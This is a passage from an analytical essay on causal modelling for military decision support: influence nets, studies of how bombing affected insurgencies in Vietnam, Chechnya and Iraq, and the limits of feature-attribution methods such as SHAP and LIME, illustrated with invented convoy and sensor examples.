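*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this sort from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The method generates thousands of alternative actions for a mechanised battalion, estimates battle outcomes and rates of advance from field manuals, and revises the courses of action as the fighting develops. It is also a reason for a plan that none of the thousands of others tried did better, but a commander can't check that by hand as she can check 28 against 30.

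### Influence nets

Military planners have had a simpler relative of the influence diagram since the 1990s. In 1996, Rosen and Smith, who worked for a defence contractor, described influence nets and SIAM, a program for building them, in *Influencing Global Situations*. The paper dealt with crises, whose course depends on what leaders believe and want. No large dataset of similar crises existed, so experts had to supply the numbers.

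The experts first drew events as nodes in a net and linked causes to effects. In the main example, the central event was "Saddam decides to withdraw from Kuwait peacefully". For each event at the edge of the net, they set a slider to show how likely they thought it was. For each link, they judged whether the effect would become more likely, less likely or neither if the cause were certainly true, and then if it were certainly false. The program then worked through the net and coloured every event in one of four shades of blue (true) or four shades of red (false), with grey for neither.

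A function called Pressure Points switched each starting event from certainly false to certainly true and recorded how much the probability of a chosen outcome changed. In the example, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia letting foreign troops in had the strongest influence on Saddam's belief that the US would push him out. Rosen and Smith suggested using such rankings to choose actions and to decide where to gather intelligence. The rankings are only a rough guide for gathering intelligence, because they measure how much a probability changes, not whether the decision would change. In the convoy example, the cost of an attack changed the expected loss by 10 units, but learning that cost had no value because it would not have changed the decision.

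The arithmetic behind influence nets is known as causal strength, or CAST, logic. Each event has a baseline probability, and each link has strengths between −1 and 1. A strength of 0.4 moves the probability 40% of the way from the baseline to certainty, and a strength of −0.5 moves it halfway to zero. Suppose the baseline chance of an attack on a convoy is 30%. Planners enter −0.5 for an escort and 0.4 for a bounty that the fighters' leader may have offered for destroyed vehicles, and they enter zero for the absence of either. The program fills in this table:

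| | No bounty | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| No escort | 30% | 58% |
| Escort | 15% | 25% |

For the last cell, the rule subtracts the size of each strength from 1, which gives 0.5 for the escort and 0.6 for the bounty. The combined strength is (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.6, or about −0.17, which lowers the 30% baseline by a sixth, to 25%. If there is a 50% chance of a bounty, the chance of an attack is 20% with an escort and 44% without one.

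The planners never had to judge what happens when there is both an escort and a bounty, and avoiding such judgments is the method's main attraction. A full table for an event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 rows, whereas an influence net needs 20 strengths and a baseline. Koller's lecture slides, *Independence of Causal Influence*, give a medical example in which assuming that causes act independently cut a network from 133,931,430 parameters to 8,254.

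The drawback is that the rule fixes how causes combine. If the bounty is for armoured vehicles, an escort may deter fighters when there is no bounty and attract them when there is one. No pair of separate strengths can represent this, so the planners would have to notice the problem and add a node for it. The method also rules out loops, so an event can't influence its own causes, and the usual calculation treats the starting events as independent of one another.

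Rosen and Smith warned users not to derive a single "right" answer from a net. They said that its output was a relative ranking of influences and that its main benefit was to record what experts knew and how they reasoned. That seems a fair description, but an officer needs to know whether an escort lowers the risk by more than 8 points, and she can't learn that from a relative ranking.

### Does such a model explain itself?

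A causal model can need further explanation even though anyone can inspect its arrows and numbers. The convoy table does not, because it has only four rows.

This quickly stops being true as models grow. If the officer receives five yes-or-no reports before deciding, there are 32 possible combinations of reports and more than four billion strategies, each of which assigns a choice to every combination. She only has to compare two options for the one combination she receives. But if the 30% comes from a network of fifty nodes, she won't have time to trace how it was calculated.

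A reasonable reply is to report only the arrows that decide the choice. The tool varies each input over its plausible range and shows the officer the ones that would reverse the advice. For the convoy on the dangerous road, these would be the escort's effect and the two costs, and everything upstream could stay in an appendix. However, varying one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. While the road type was unknown, changing the cost of an attack alone did not reverse the advice, but that cost mattered once the road was known to be dangerous. The tool should therefore also test pairs of inputs, at least for the few that come closest to reversing the advice.

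False precision is a more serious problem. *Decision Infrastructure for Counterinsurgency Operational Planning (DICOP)* (Freedy, Lartigue and colleagues, 2011) describes a planning tool for US Army brigades built on influence diagrams. Users linked tasks to objectives and objectives to end states, and the software scored combinations of tasks. Because users found it hard to put numbers on the links, the developers let them choose labels such as "strong" or "very weak". In one example, the software then calculated an average utility of 76.5 for the top course of action, a more precise figure than the users' knowledge could support.

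Freedy and colleagues acknowledged that the values varied from user to user, but argued that thinking critically about the links was already better than current practice. That may well be true, but their evidence is thin. They tried the tool at a brigade's training exercise in 2010, where the company's staff operated it and judged it by their own criteria. The brigade commander who praised it also co-wrote the paper. The trial shows that the tool could fit into a brigade's routine, but not that officers could tell good advice from bad.

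The obvious remedy is to give ranges instead of single numbers. The records include only 100 unescorted convoys on dangerous roads, so the 95% confidence interval for the escort's effect there is wide, about 0 to 20 percentage points, and the reversal point of 8 is well inside it. On safe roads, the interval is about −1 to 5 points, entirely below 8. The records therefore strongly support sending convoys on safe roads without escorts, but only weakly support escorting those on dangerous roads. The figures "28 against 30" and "10 against 4" don't show this difference clearly.

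Even with a range, 10 points is still the best estimate, and the escort is still the better bet if the officer has to decide tonight. The range mainly helps her judge how readily to overrule the tool based on her own knowledge of the road.

People may also disagree about how bad a loss would be, such as the loss of the outpost that lends its vehicles, but they don't always have to settle the exact figure. Suppose the escort's 8 units represent a rise of 4 percentage points in the outpost's risk of falling, which puts the loss of the outpost at 200 units. The advice reverses at 250, so it stays the same whether the staff puts that loss at 100 or 200.

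An expected loss also doesn't show how the losses are spread. With an escort, the convoy faces a 20% chance of losing 108 units and otherwise loses 8. Without one, it faces a 30% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. A commander who couldn't absorb another attack this month might reasonably give up more than 10 units for the escort. DICOP drew a risk profile for each course of action to show this spread, which is a good idea and takes the user very little time.

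Critics in the armed forces have attacked the whole approach. Influence nets were a tool for effects-based operations, a style of planning that works backwards from the changes commanders want in an enemy's behaviour. In 2008 General James Mattis, who led US Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff to stop using its terms and concepts. He objected in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the approach assumed a level of predictability nobody could achieve and required "an unattainable level of knowledge of the enemy". He conceded that elements of it worked for closed systems such as power grids and railways. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* replied that the practice he described had drifted from the original concept.

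Part of Mattis's argument goes too far. He wrote that it is not scientifically possible to predict the outcome of an action accurately, but a commander who refuses to compare 20% with 30% still has to decide whether to send the convoy with an escort. He also complained that effects-based planning had led American headquarters to demand too much information. Calculating the value of information can limit those demands. If learning the road type gains 1 unit and waiting for a drone loses 3, the convoy should leave without waiting.

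His point that the enemy adapts is much harder to answer. The convoy table records how fighters behaved under the old escort habits. Once escorts appear on every dangerous road, fighters may move to the safe ones. An escort that halves the risk there becomes worth sending when the attack rate on unescorted convoys passes 16%, but the officer couldn't tell from the table that this was about to happen. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) combines causal networks with game theory, which treats the enemy as a second decision-maker. This kind of model suits the problem, but it also requires the enemy's options and preferences, which are harder to learn than attack rates.

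The last difficulty is that a diagram shows only the variables someone put in it. If the diagram omits the hour of travel, and that hour explains all of the escort's apparent effect, as in the earlier day and night example, then every escort the tool recommends on a dangerous road wastes 8 units. Rosen and Smith proposed treating disagreement between the computed probability and the experts' intuition as a sign that something might be missing, but here the two would probably agree.

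The reversal point still gives the officer some protection here. She may know that escorts rarely drive at night but be unable to redraw the diagram or recalculate the table. However, she knows from the explanation that the estimated drop is 10 points and that the advice holds only if the drop is at least 8. She therefore only has to judge whether the difference between day and night could account for more than 2 of those points.

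## Where does causal knowledge about war come from?

The advice to escort the convoy depends on the 10-point drop in the chance of an attack, which in the example came from 500 invented trips. A real staff could look for such a number in expert judgement, written reports, simulations, or records of what happened when forces did and did not take the action.

Randomised experiments would usually be better than any of these, but they are rare in war. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, argue that bombing places at random would be unethical, and that it would also be uninformative because armed forces bomb where they think it will work best. Experiments with aid are more feasible. Dell and Querubin cite a randomised study which found that Afghanistan's largest development programme improved security only in regions that were already relatively secure.

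### What experts can and can't put a number on

Experts are often the only source available, but their judgments can be inaccurate, as some were in Vietnam. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American advisers graded the security of each hamlet from A to E. Two studies the next year found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets.

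The United States then hired a consulting firm to build a more objective measure. Advisers would answer 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer would calculate the grade. The calculation required the probability of each answer in a very secure hamlet, a somewhat secure one and so on. For one part of the system, the designers asked military field officers to estimate these probabilities. Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

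Those officers were describing places that people could visit. The effect of an action is harder to judge because nobody sees the same hamlet both with and without the bombing. People disagreed even about whether bombing would weaken or strengthen the insurgency. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that bombing would deter guerrilla warfare by punishing it. Sceptics expected the bombs to hit civilians and drive the survivors towards the insurgents. In an influence net, Bundy's camp would have entered a negative strength for the link from bombing to insurgency and the sceptics a positive one, and the average might have been close to zero, which neither camp believed.

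Experts are probably more useful for deciding which arrows to draw in a causal diagram, such as the one from darkness to the choice of escort, than for estimating how strong each effect is.

### Extracting causes from text

A staff can also look for causes in what other people have written. DARPA supported this approach through its Causal Exploration programme. In *Causal Exploration of Complex Operational Environments*, the agency criticises most existing modelling tools for serving a single purpose, needing expert modellers to run them, and depending on databases that are not updated automatically. It wanted planners to be able to build and maintain a causal model of the particular conflict they faced.

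One contractor, BAE Systems (2018), announced a first-phase contract worth $4.2 million for software that would combine reasoning algorithms with simulations. In a talk, Joshua Elliott of DARPA described the planning process as slow and manual, with lots of sticky notes. The new tools let experts draw their understanding of a conflict as a graph, attach details to its nodes and arrows, and record where the information came from. Elliott presented the tools as a way to assist planners rather than automate planning.

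A component called ELICIT was meant to supply some of the causal links in the planners' models. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC ISI) describes two ways it finds them. It can extract a link from a single document, such as one that says "the attack led to further protests". It can also count attacks across many documents, take the number of protests from a database, and look for a relationship between the two series over time.

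Neither method measures a causal effect. The sentence about protests records what its writer believed, and if ten newspapers reprint it, there will be ten documents supporting the link but no new evidence. The two series may rise together because an election is approaching. An enemy who knows that the software reads discussion forums can post false claims there.

Text may be more useful for finding possible confounders. If a patrol report mentions that escorts turn back at dusk, software that adds "hour of travel" to the diagram could prevent the error that made escorts look effective in the earlier example. Planners would still need other evidence to estimate the size of the effect.

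The programme is a useful example of how to assemble a causal model, but the public accounts by DARPA, BAE Systems, USC ISI and Elliott describe its aims and designs. None includes a test of whether the extracted links were true, or of whether planners chose better plans with the models than without them.

### Simulations that fit the past

A simulation calculates outcomes from rules about how weapons, vehicles and people behave. The rules for people are much harder to test than the rules for shells. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still receive models that have not been adequately validated. For comparison, the paper notes that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even with good instruments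 and well-understood physical laws.

A simulation can reproduce the past and still predict wrongly when conditions change. Suppose one simulation assumes that fighters spot 60% of unescorted convoys and attack half of those they spot, while another assumes that they spot every convoy and attack 30%. Both match the recorded attack rate of 30%, so the records can't be used to tell which is right. If the fighters then acquire a drone that spots every convoy, the first simulation predicts an attack rate of 50% and the second still predicts 30%.

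A better test would be to write down the predictions before each trip and compare them with what happens. A headquarters that sends out a thousand convoys can do this, but it is hardly possible to test a model of a whole campaign this way, because each campaign happens once and no other has quite the same conditions.

### When an arbitrary rule or chance picks the targets

Researchers can sometimes find an accident in the records that partly substitutes for random assignment. Dell and Querubin found one in how the revised hamlet system rounded its scores. The computer grouped most of the answers into 19 topics, gave each topic a score from 1 to 5, rounded these scores to whole numbers and combined them into an overall grade. A topic score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, so a tiny difference could change the hamlet's grade.

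Air planners considered the grade, along with other factors such as enemy movements, when they allocated bombing missions. They never saw the unrounded scores, which the computer didn't save. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair and from data tapes that survived because lawyers had subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM. They then compared hamlets that fell just short of a higher grade with hamlets that just reached it. The two groups were about equally secure, but from then until the Americans withdrew, the hamlets that fell just short had air or artillery strikes near homes in 4.4 more months out of every 100.

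The hamlets with more strikes ended up with more insurgent activity. Dell and Querubin essentially divided the gap in insurgent activity by the gap in bombing, a method called instrumental variables. They estimated the effect of going from no strikes to the average of strikes in 26% of months. This increased the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. It also increased the chance of an insurgent attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month by 9 percentage points, compared with an average of 16%.

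This works only if nothing else that matters changes abruptly at the rounding threshold, and if the grade affected the insurgency only through bombing. Dell and Querubin could check these assumptions unusually well. The two groups of hamlets looked similar beforehand, and in the following quarter they did not differ in ground operations, naval attacks or aid teams. During a trial of the system in 1969, the computer calculated the grades but nobody passed them on, and falling below a threshold that year made no difference to later bombing.

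The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points for the guerrilla squads and −1 to 18 points for attacks. The 27-point figure also comes from scaling up a small difference in bombing almost sixfold, which assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. It applies only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. Dell and Querubin point out that planners with detailed intelligence on an important target would have bombed it regardless of its grade.

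The study also found a feedback loop. Bombing made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next grade and led to more bombing. A modern tool that recommends strikes on insecure places could create the same loop if nobody estimates how the strikes affect security.

In Chechnya, Russian shelling was the nearest thing to random assignment. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 artillery strikes on or near settlements between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. About 70% came from a base that practised "harassment and interdiction", firing at random times without any sign of enemy movement. Lyall attributes most of the rest to drunkenness and accidents. He calls such shelling morally abhorrent and says it is rightly regarded as a war crime.

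Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar unshelled one on factors such as population, poverty, altitude and earlier insurgent attacks. The average number of attacks in the shelled villages fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before the shelling to 1.50 in the 90 days after it. In the comparison villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The average therefore fell by 0.51 attacks more in the shelled villages, a reduction of 24%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the shelling.

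The argument that chance picked the villages is weaker here than in Vietnam. None of the village features Lyall recorded predicted the shelling much better than guessing, but he accepts that the Russians may have had private information about particular villages. For this reason, he matched villages on earlier attacks and Russian sweeps. The Duck of Minerva blog post *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) questions whether harassment fire is truly random. Gunners who fire at random times may not choose villages at random.

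Gaps in the records might also explain part of the fall in attacks. Lyall counted attacks using more than 35 sources, including news reports, human rights groups, official statements and rebel websites. If shelling drove away the people who would have reported an attack, the count would fall even if the fighters were as active as before. Using many sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

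Lyall found no sign that the violence had shifted to neighbouring villages. Attacks fell by about 7% in the neighbours of shelled villages and 6% in the neighbours of the comparison villages. He checked because a common objection to findings like his is that the insurgents may have moved.

### When commanders pick the targets

Most decisions in war don't involve a chance event that researchers can use to isolate the decision's effects. *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data* (Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,246 American airstrikes and 68,573 insurgent attacks in Iraq between February 2007 and July 2008. Commanders planned only about 5% of the strikes in advance. The great majority supported troops under attack, so violence would have been higher around airstrikes even if the strikes had no effect on it.

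The researchers treated each day as a map of strikes and attacks. They modelled how likely each day's pattern of strikes was, given recent attacks, earlier air operations, population, roads and aid spending. Then they chose a strategy to evaluate, such as more strikes per day in the same places, and gave more weight to the days that resembled it. If a day's pattern was twice as likely under that strategy as under actual practice, the day counted double.

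For a strategy that lasts several days, the daily weights multiply. A weight of 1.1 a day becomes about 17 over 30 days, so a few stretches of the war can dominate an estimate of long-term effects. The records include a very large number of attacks but cover only about 500 days, which is not many for this purpose.

This approach has the advantage of allowing for a strike's effects in other districts and later weeks. Papadogeorgou and colleagues found that more airstrikes might reduce attacks at first but increase them in the longer run. Concentrating the strikes on Baghdad appeared to shift attacks towards Mosul, and they found some evidence of displacement as far as 400 km away. A comparison of neighbouring villages, such as Lyall's, would miss a shift over that distance.

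A follow-up study, *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025), found that the increase in attacks became statistically significant after 7 to 10 days of intensified strikes. The increase was largest near American bases and units with many vehicles. Strikes on homes and other civilian buildings were no more likely to provoke attacks than strikes on military targets. The researchers concluded that the insurgents were mainly trying to prove they could still hit back, whereas Dell and Querubin had suggested that grievances over civilian deaths drove the reaction in Vietnam. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2022 study, and the follow-up extends its method, so it does not independently confirm that airstrikes increased attacks.

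The method works only if the model of how commanders chose their targets is right. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which assumes that treatment in one place doesn't affect any other place. It calls that assumption untenable for the airstrikes in Iraq. An analyst therefore has to rely on one assumption or the other.

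### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Suppose Iraqi insurgents were preparing an offensive, and an intercepted message about it led American commanders to order more strikes. The offensive would produce more attacks, and if the message was not in the data, the strikes would appear to have caused the increase. No one can rule out such a confounder, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to overturn the finding.

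The convoys make the calculation easy to follow. On dangerous roads, fighters attacked 30% of the unescorted convoys and 20% of the escorted ones, which is 1.5 times as many. Suppose the records leave out darkness. If attacks are *r* times as common at night, and a share *p* of unescorted convoys and a share *q* of escorted ones travel at night, darkness alone multiplies the attack rate of the unescorted convoys, relative to the escorted ones, by

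(1 + (*r* − 1)*p*) / (1 + (*r* − 1)*q*).

In the earlier day and night example, *r* was 5, *p* was 50% and *q* was 25%. This gives 3/2, or 1.5, so darkness explained the whole difference. The next table keeps *q* at 25% and shows how many unescorted convoys would have to travel at night to overturn the finding or the advice. The last column assumes that an escort cuts the risk by the same proportion by day and by night.

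| How much more common attacks are at night | Night share that removes the escort's effect | Night share that cuts the effect to just under 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 88% | 35% |
| 3 times | 63% | 31% |
| 5 times | 50% | 29% |

The finding that escorts help at all is fairly robust. If attacks are three times as common at night, unescorted convoys would have to travel at night two and a half times as often as escorted ones for darkness to explain the whole effect. If attacks are less than 1.8 times as common at night, darkness can't explain the whole effect even if every unescorted convoy travels then.

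The advice to send an escort is much more fragile, because it reverses if the drop is less than 8 points. This happens if 31% of unescorted convoys travel at night rather than 25%, and few transport officers could rule out such a small difference from memory. A sensitivity analysis for a commander should therefore test whether the drop could be small enough to reverse the advice, rather than whether it could be zero.

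The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a general method in which the analyst takes two cases that look the same in the records and supposes that a hidden factor made one more likely to receive the treatment. The analyst then increases that difference until the conclusion no longer holds. Papadogeorgou and colleagues adapted the method to their maps of Iraq. They described their findings as "somewhat sensitive" to unmeasured confounders and called for further analysis before anyone draws definite conclusions.

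### Carrying a finding to another war

The results of the three original studies point in different directions:

| | Vietnam | Chechnya | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force used | Mostly air strikes | Artillery | Airstrikes |
| What the researchers compared | Hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold | Shelled villages and similar unshelled ones | Strategies for the whole country |
| Period | Until the US withdrawal | 90 days | Up to a month of changed strikes |
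| Effect on insurgent attacks | Up 9 points | Down 24% | Probably up in the longer run |
| Main weakness | Imprecise, and limited to borderline hamlets | Shelling may not have been random | Possible hidden confounders |

The findings could all be true, since they concern different wars and different uses of force. Attacks in Iraq may have fallen before they rose, so results there could depend on the period studied. But the length of time studied doesn't explain why the findings from Vietnam and Chechnya differ. Dell and Querubin found that bombing in Vietnam had already made security worse in the first quarter after the grade, a period about as long as Lyall's 90 days.

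Other differences may matter more. The Americans were foreigners in Vietnam and Iraq, and Dell and Querubin suggest that people may react more strongly when a foreign power harms civilians. The Chechen rebels were organised mainly by village, and Lyall argues that groups which depend heavily on local people are the most likely to stop attacking when those people ask them to. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell which is right from three wars that differ in so many ways.

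Lyall expected his result to apply to other wars because about two thirds of civil wars since 1945 were at least partly ethnic, as Chechnya's was, and the country's terrain and income were not unusual. The later findings from Vietnam and Iraq count against that expectation. Lyall also worked on both Iraq studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups of researchers. Evidently, even the direction of an effect can differ between wars that are similar in terrain, income and type of conflict.

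Analysts can adjust an average effect for a new setting when they know what makes the effect vary. In the convoy records, an escort cuts the risk by 10 points on dangerous roads and 2 points on safe ones, for an average of 6. In a new sector where only 20% of convoys use dangerous roads, the expected average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. This calculation assumes that escorts work equally well on each type of road in both sectors. If the fighters in the new sector have anti-tank missiles that make escorts less effective, reweighting the old records won't give the right answer.

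Researchers have begun to collect the information that such calculations need, including the finding that attacks increased more near units with many vehicles. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Spatio-Temporal Causal Inference*, Zhou, Imai and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how economic aid changes the effect of airstrikes. This work could help predict the effects of strikes in parts of Iraq with different amounts of aid, but using it in another country would still require judging whether people there would react in the same way.

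The enemy can also change the effect deliberately. According to Dell and Querubin, the Soviets watched for American bombers heading towards the Viet Cong headquarters and passed on warnings. The rounding thresholds remained useful to researchers partly because nobody could manipulate them. The probabilities were classified, and calculating a hamlet's exact score required one of the world's most powerful computers. If an enemy learns what triggers a modern tool's recommendations, it can stage or avoid those triggers, and then the patterns in the tool's records will no longer hold.

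This gives some support to General Mattis's complaint that effects-based operations required unattainable knowledge of the enemy, especially where a plan depends on a long chain of effects. Suppose planners expect airstrikes to weaken a militia, the weakened militia to lose recruits, and that loss to make its leader negotiate. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that all three happen is 34%. The three studies disagree about the first step. Defenders of the approach replied that headquarters had strayed from the original idea, but returning to it would not make these probabilities easier to estimate.

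A single short link, such as the one from an escort to an attack on the same day, is a more realistic target. A headquarters can observe hundreds of cases, and its officers know many of the likely confounders. The tool should still give the origin of its estimate next to the estimate itself, for example:

> The 10-point figure comes from 500 trips on dangerous roads in this sector. It does not account for the hour of travel. All the trips took place before the fighters had drones.

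## What do methods for explaining a trained model show?

The convoy officer can inspect an influence diagram because someone wrote down its arrows and probabilities. Most tools that identify objects or forecast attacks are instead neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell why a trained model produced a particular output by reading those numbers, so researchers have devised methods to try to work out what drove it.

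### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

The most common approach is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. Many attribution methods use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They treat the inputs as the team members and the output as the winnings to be divided.

Suppose a trained model forecasts the chance of an attack from the type of road and the hour, and the four combinations are equally common:

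| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous road | 10% | 50% |
| Safe road | 2% | 6% |

The average forecast is 17%. Tonight's convoy will take a dangerous road in the dark, so its forecast is 50%, and the scores must add up to the extra 33 points. If only the road is known, the average forecast is 30%, so the road adds 13 points and the hour then adds the other 20. In the opposite order, the hour adds 11 points and the road adds 22. The Shapley value of an input is the average number of points it adds across all the orders, which gives 17.5 points to the road and 15.5 to the hour.

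For *n* inputs, the score of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {*j*}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so SHAP, a popular method of this type, usually estimates the scores.

LIME, another popular method, makes many small changes to the case at hand, runs the model on each version and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example from LIME's developers in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, a saliency map colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would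 alter the output. If the model has labelled a vehicle as a launcher, an analyst would hope to see the map highlight the rails rather than the trees.

All of these scores describe the model, but people can easily mistake them for effects in the world. Suppose a cruder model forecasts attacks only from whether a convoy has an escort. It has learned the misleading total attack rates from the invented records, 16.4% with an escort and 9.2% without, and its average forecast is 12.8%. For an escorted convoy, the escort's score is therefore +3.6 points. This explanation is faithful, because the escort does raise the model's forecast that far above its average. An officer who mistook the score for the escort's effect on risk would cancel the escort, although escorts in those records cut the risk by 6 points.

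### The wind sensor

The escort's score misleads because the model left out the type of road. But scores can mislead even when a model has all the data it needs and uses them perfectly.

Suppose two roadside acoustic sensors are used to detect vehicles. Sensor A records the target's signal plus the wind, while sensor B stands farther off and records only the wind. The best detector subtracts B's reading from A's. If the signal is 1 and the wind is 2, A reads 3, B reads 2 and the detector outputs 1, which is the signal. Both the signal and the wind average zero, so replacing A's reading with its average lowers the output by 3, and replacing B's raises it by 2. The Shapley scores are therefore +3 for A and −2 for B.

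An operator would naturally conclude that the sensors disagree, with A giving strong evidence of a target and B giving fairly strong evidence against one. That is wrong, because the wind blows just as hard whether or not there is a target, and so B's reading by itself carries no information about targets. The mistake gets worse as the wind rises:

| Wind | A reads | B reads | Detector's output | A's score | B's score |
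|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +3 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | +6 | −5 |

The target and the output are the same in every row. On a gusty night, however, the operator sees +6 against −5 and may dismiss a good detection as a close call. An operator who knows that B can't hear vehicles may instead wrongly decide that the detector is relying on irrelevant input and disconnect B, which would make the next gust of 5 look like a strong target.

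A more useful explanation would be "A reads 3, but 2 of that is wind." It uses the same numbers but requires knowing what causes the readings, which the model's weights don't contain.

Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor. It improves a prediction by removing noise from another input, even though it isn't associated with what the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Lighting and weather can play the same role in images, including those from drones.

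They list SHAP, LIME, gradients (which many saliency maps use) and several other methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. They argue that this makes the scores unreliable for most of the purposes people have in mind, such as checking a model against an expert's knowledge or deciding what to change in the world. They also point out that simple models have the same problem. The formula A − B is easy to read, but readers can easily misunderstand its minus sign in the same way as the score of −2.

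The scores also depend on the value that replaces an unknown input. Using the sensor's overall average gives +3 and −2. Another method estimates the missing reading from the other sensor. If the signal and the wind vary equally and follow bell curves, a reading of 3 at A suggests that about 1.5 of it is wind, and the scores become +1.25 and −0.25.

The computer scientist Dominik Janzing and colleagues have argued for the first option. A model's inputs cause its output, so we can find out what an input does by setting it independently of the others. The second option can give credit to an input that the model ignores because it is correlated with one that the model uses. This is a good argument for reading the scores as causal effects on the model's output, but it doesn't show that B's −2 is a fact about vehicles.

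*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that Shapley values give a suppressor a score of zero when they measure how much of the variation in the target each input accounts for. But that score would suggest that the operator can safely unplug sensor B.

An input can be called "important" because it influences the model's decision or because it is statistically related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates these meanings and argues that an input without the statistical relation should not count as important. That rule suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but someone who maintains the sensors also needs to know about B, which is half of the detector, so a single score can't serve both.

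### Can the scores predict what the model will do?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can't reliably show how a model would respond to a change. An officer therefore can't rely on scores from these methods to tell whether the model's forecast would fall if the convoy had one fewer truck, even though that question is only about the model.

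The proof covers any method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between this forecast and the average one, as 17.5 and 15.5 added up to 33. The second is linearity, which means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case, such as an all-black image. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, someone who uses such a method to predict how the model responds to a change in an input can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

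For example, suppose a model uses only the number of trucks to forecast the risk of an attack on a convoy. Its average forecast is 20%, and its forecast for a ten-truck convoy is 30%. Completeness then requires the score for the number of trucks to be +10, whatever the model forecasts for nine or eleven trucks. One model's forecast might rise with every truck, while another's might peak at eight trucks and then fall because the largest convoys in the records had more guards. Removing a truck lowers the forecast in the first model and raises it in the second, but the officer sees +10 in both.

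A score of zero can mislead in the same way, because a Shapley value near zero doesn't generally show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded from such values that some eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores are fine for some models, including plain weighted sums. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and recommends scoring groups of inputs instead. This would work well for the roadside sensors, because A and B as a group would score +1, which is the true signal.

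Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, running the model many times with different inputs. For example, an officer who wants to know whether the recommendation would change if there were nine trucks can enter that number and compare the results.

### What the scores are good for

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), goes further and argues that trying to explain opaque models to their users after the fact is misconceived. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model of the original. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not have been opaque, so the explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify how well a system performs.

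This dilemma seems too strong. A road map also leaves out most of the terrain, but drivers can rely on it if someone has checked the roads. A simple model that predicts a tool's output correctly 95% of the time can be useful if its users know which cases it gets wrong. The practical complaint is better supported, because the critique cites a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and few let users interact with them.

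The main reply is that explanation methods help developers find faults, which Afroogh and colleagues concede. Haufe and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a watermark happened to correlate with the right answer in the training images, so a model could use it as a shortcut. Explanation methods helped researchers discover this. A drone analyst would want to know if a launcher detector relied on a watermark in the same way, because enemy launchers in the field wouldn't have one.

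The reply is convincing for developers because they can test what the score suggests. A developer who sees a bright patch over the watermark can erase the watermark and run the model again. If the label changes, the model was using the watermark; otherwise, the developer has lost a few minutes. An operator deciding how to respond to a detection usually can't run that test, so a false lead does far more harm.

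### Changing an input and watching the decision

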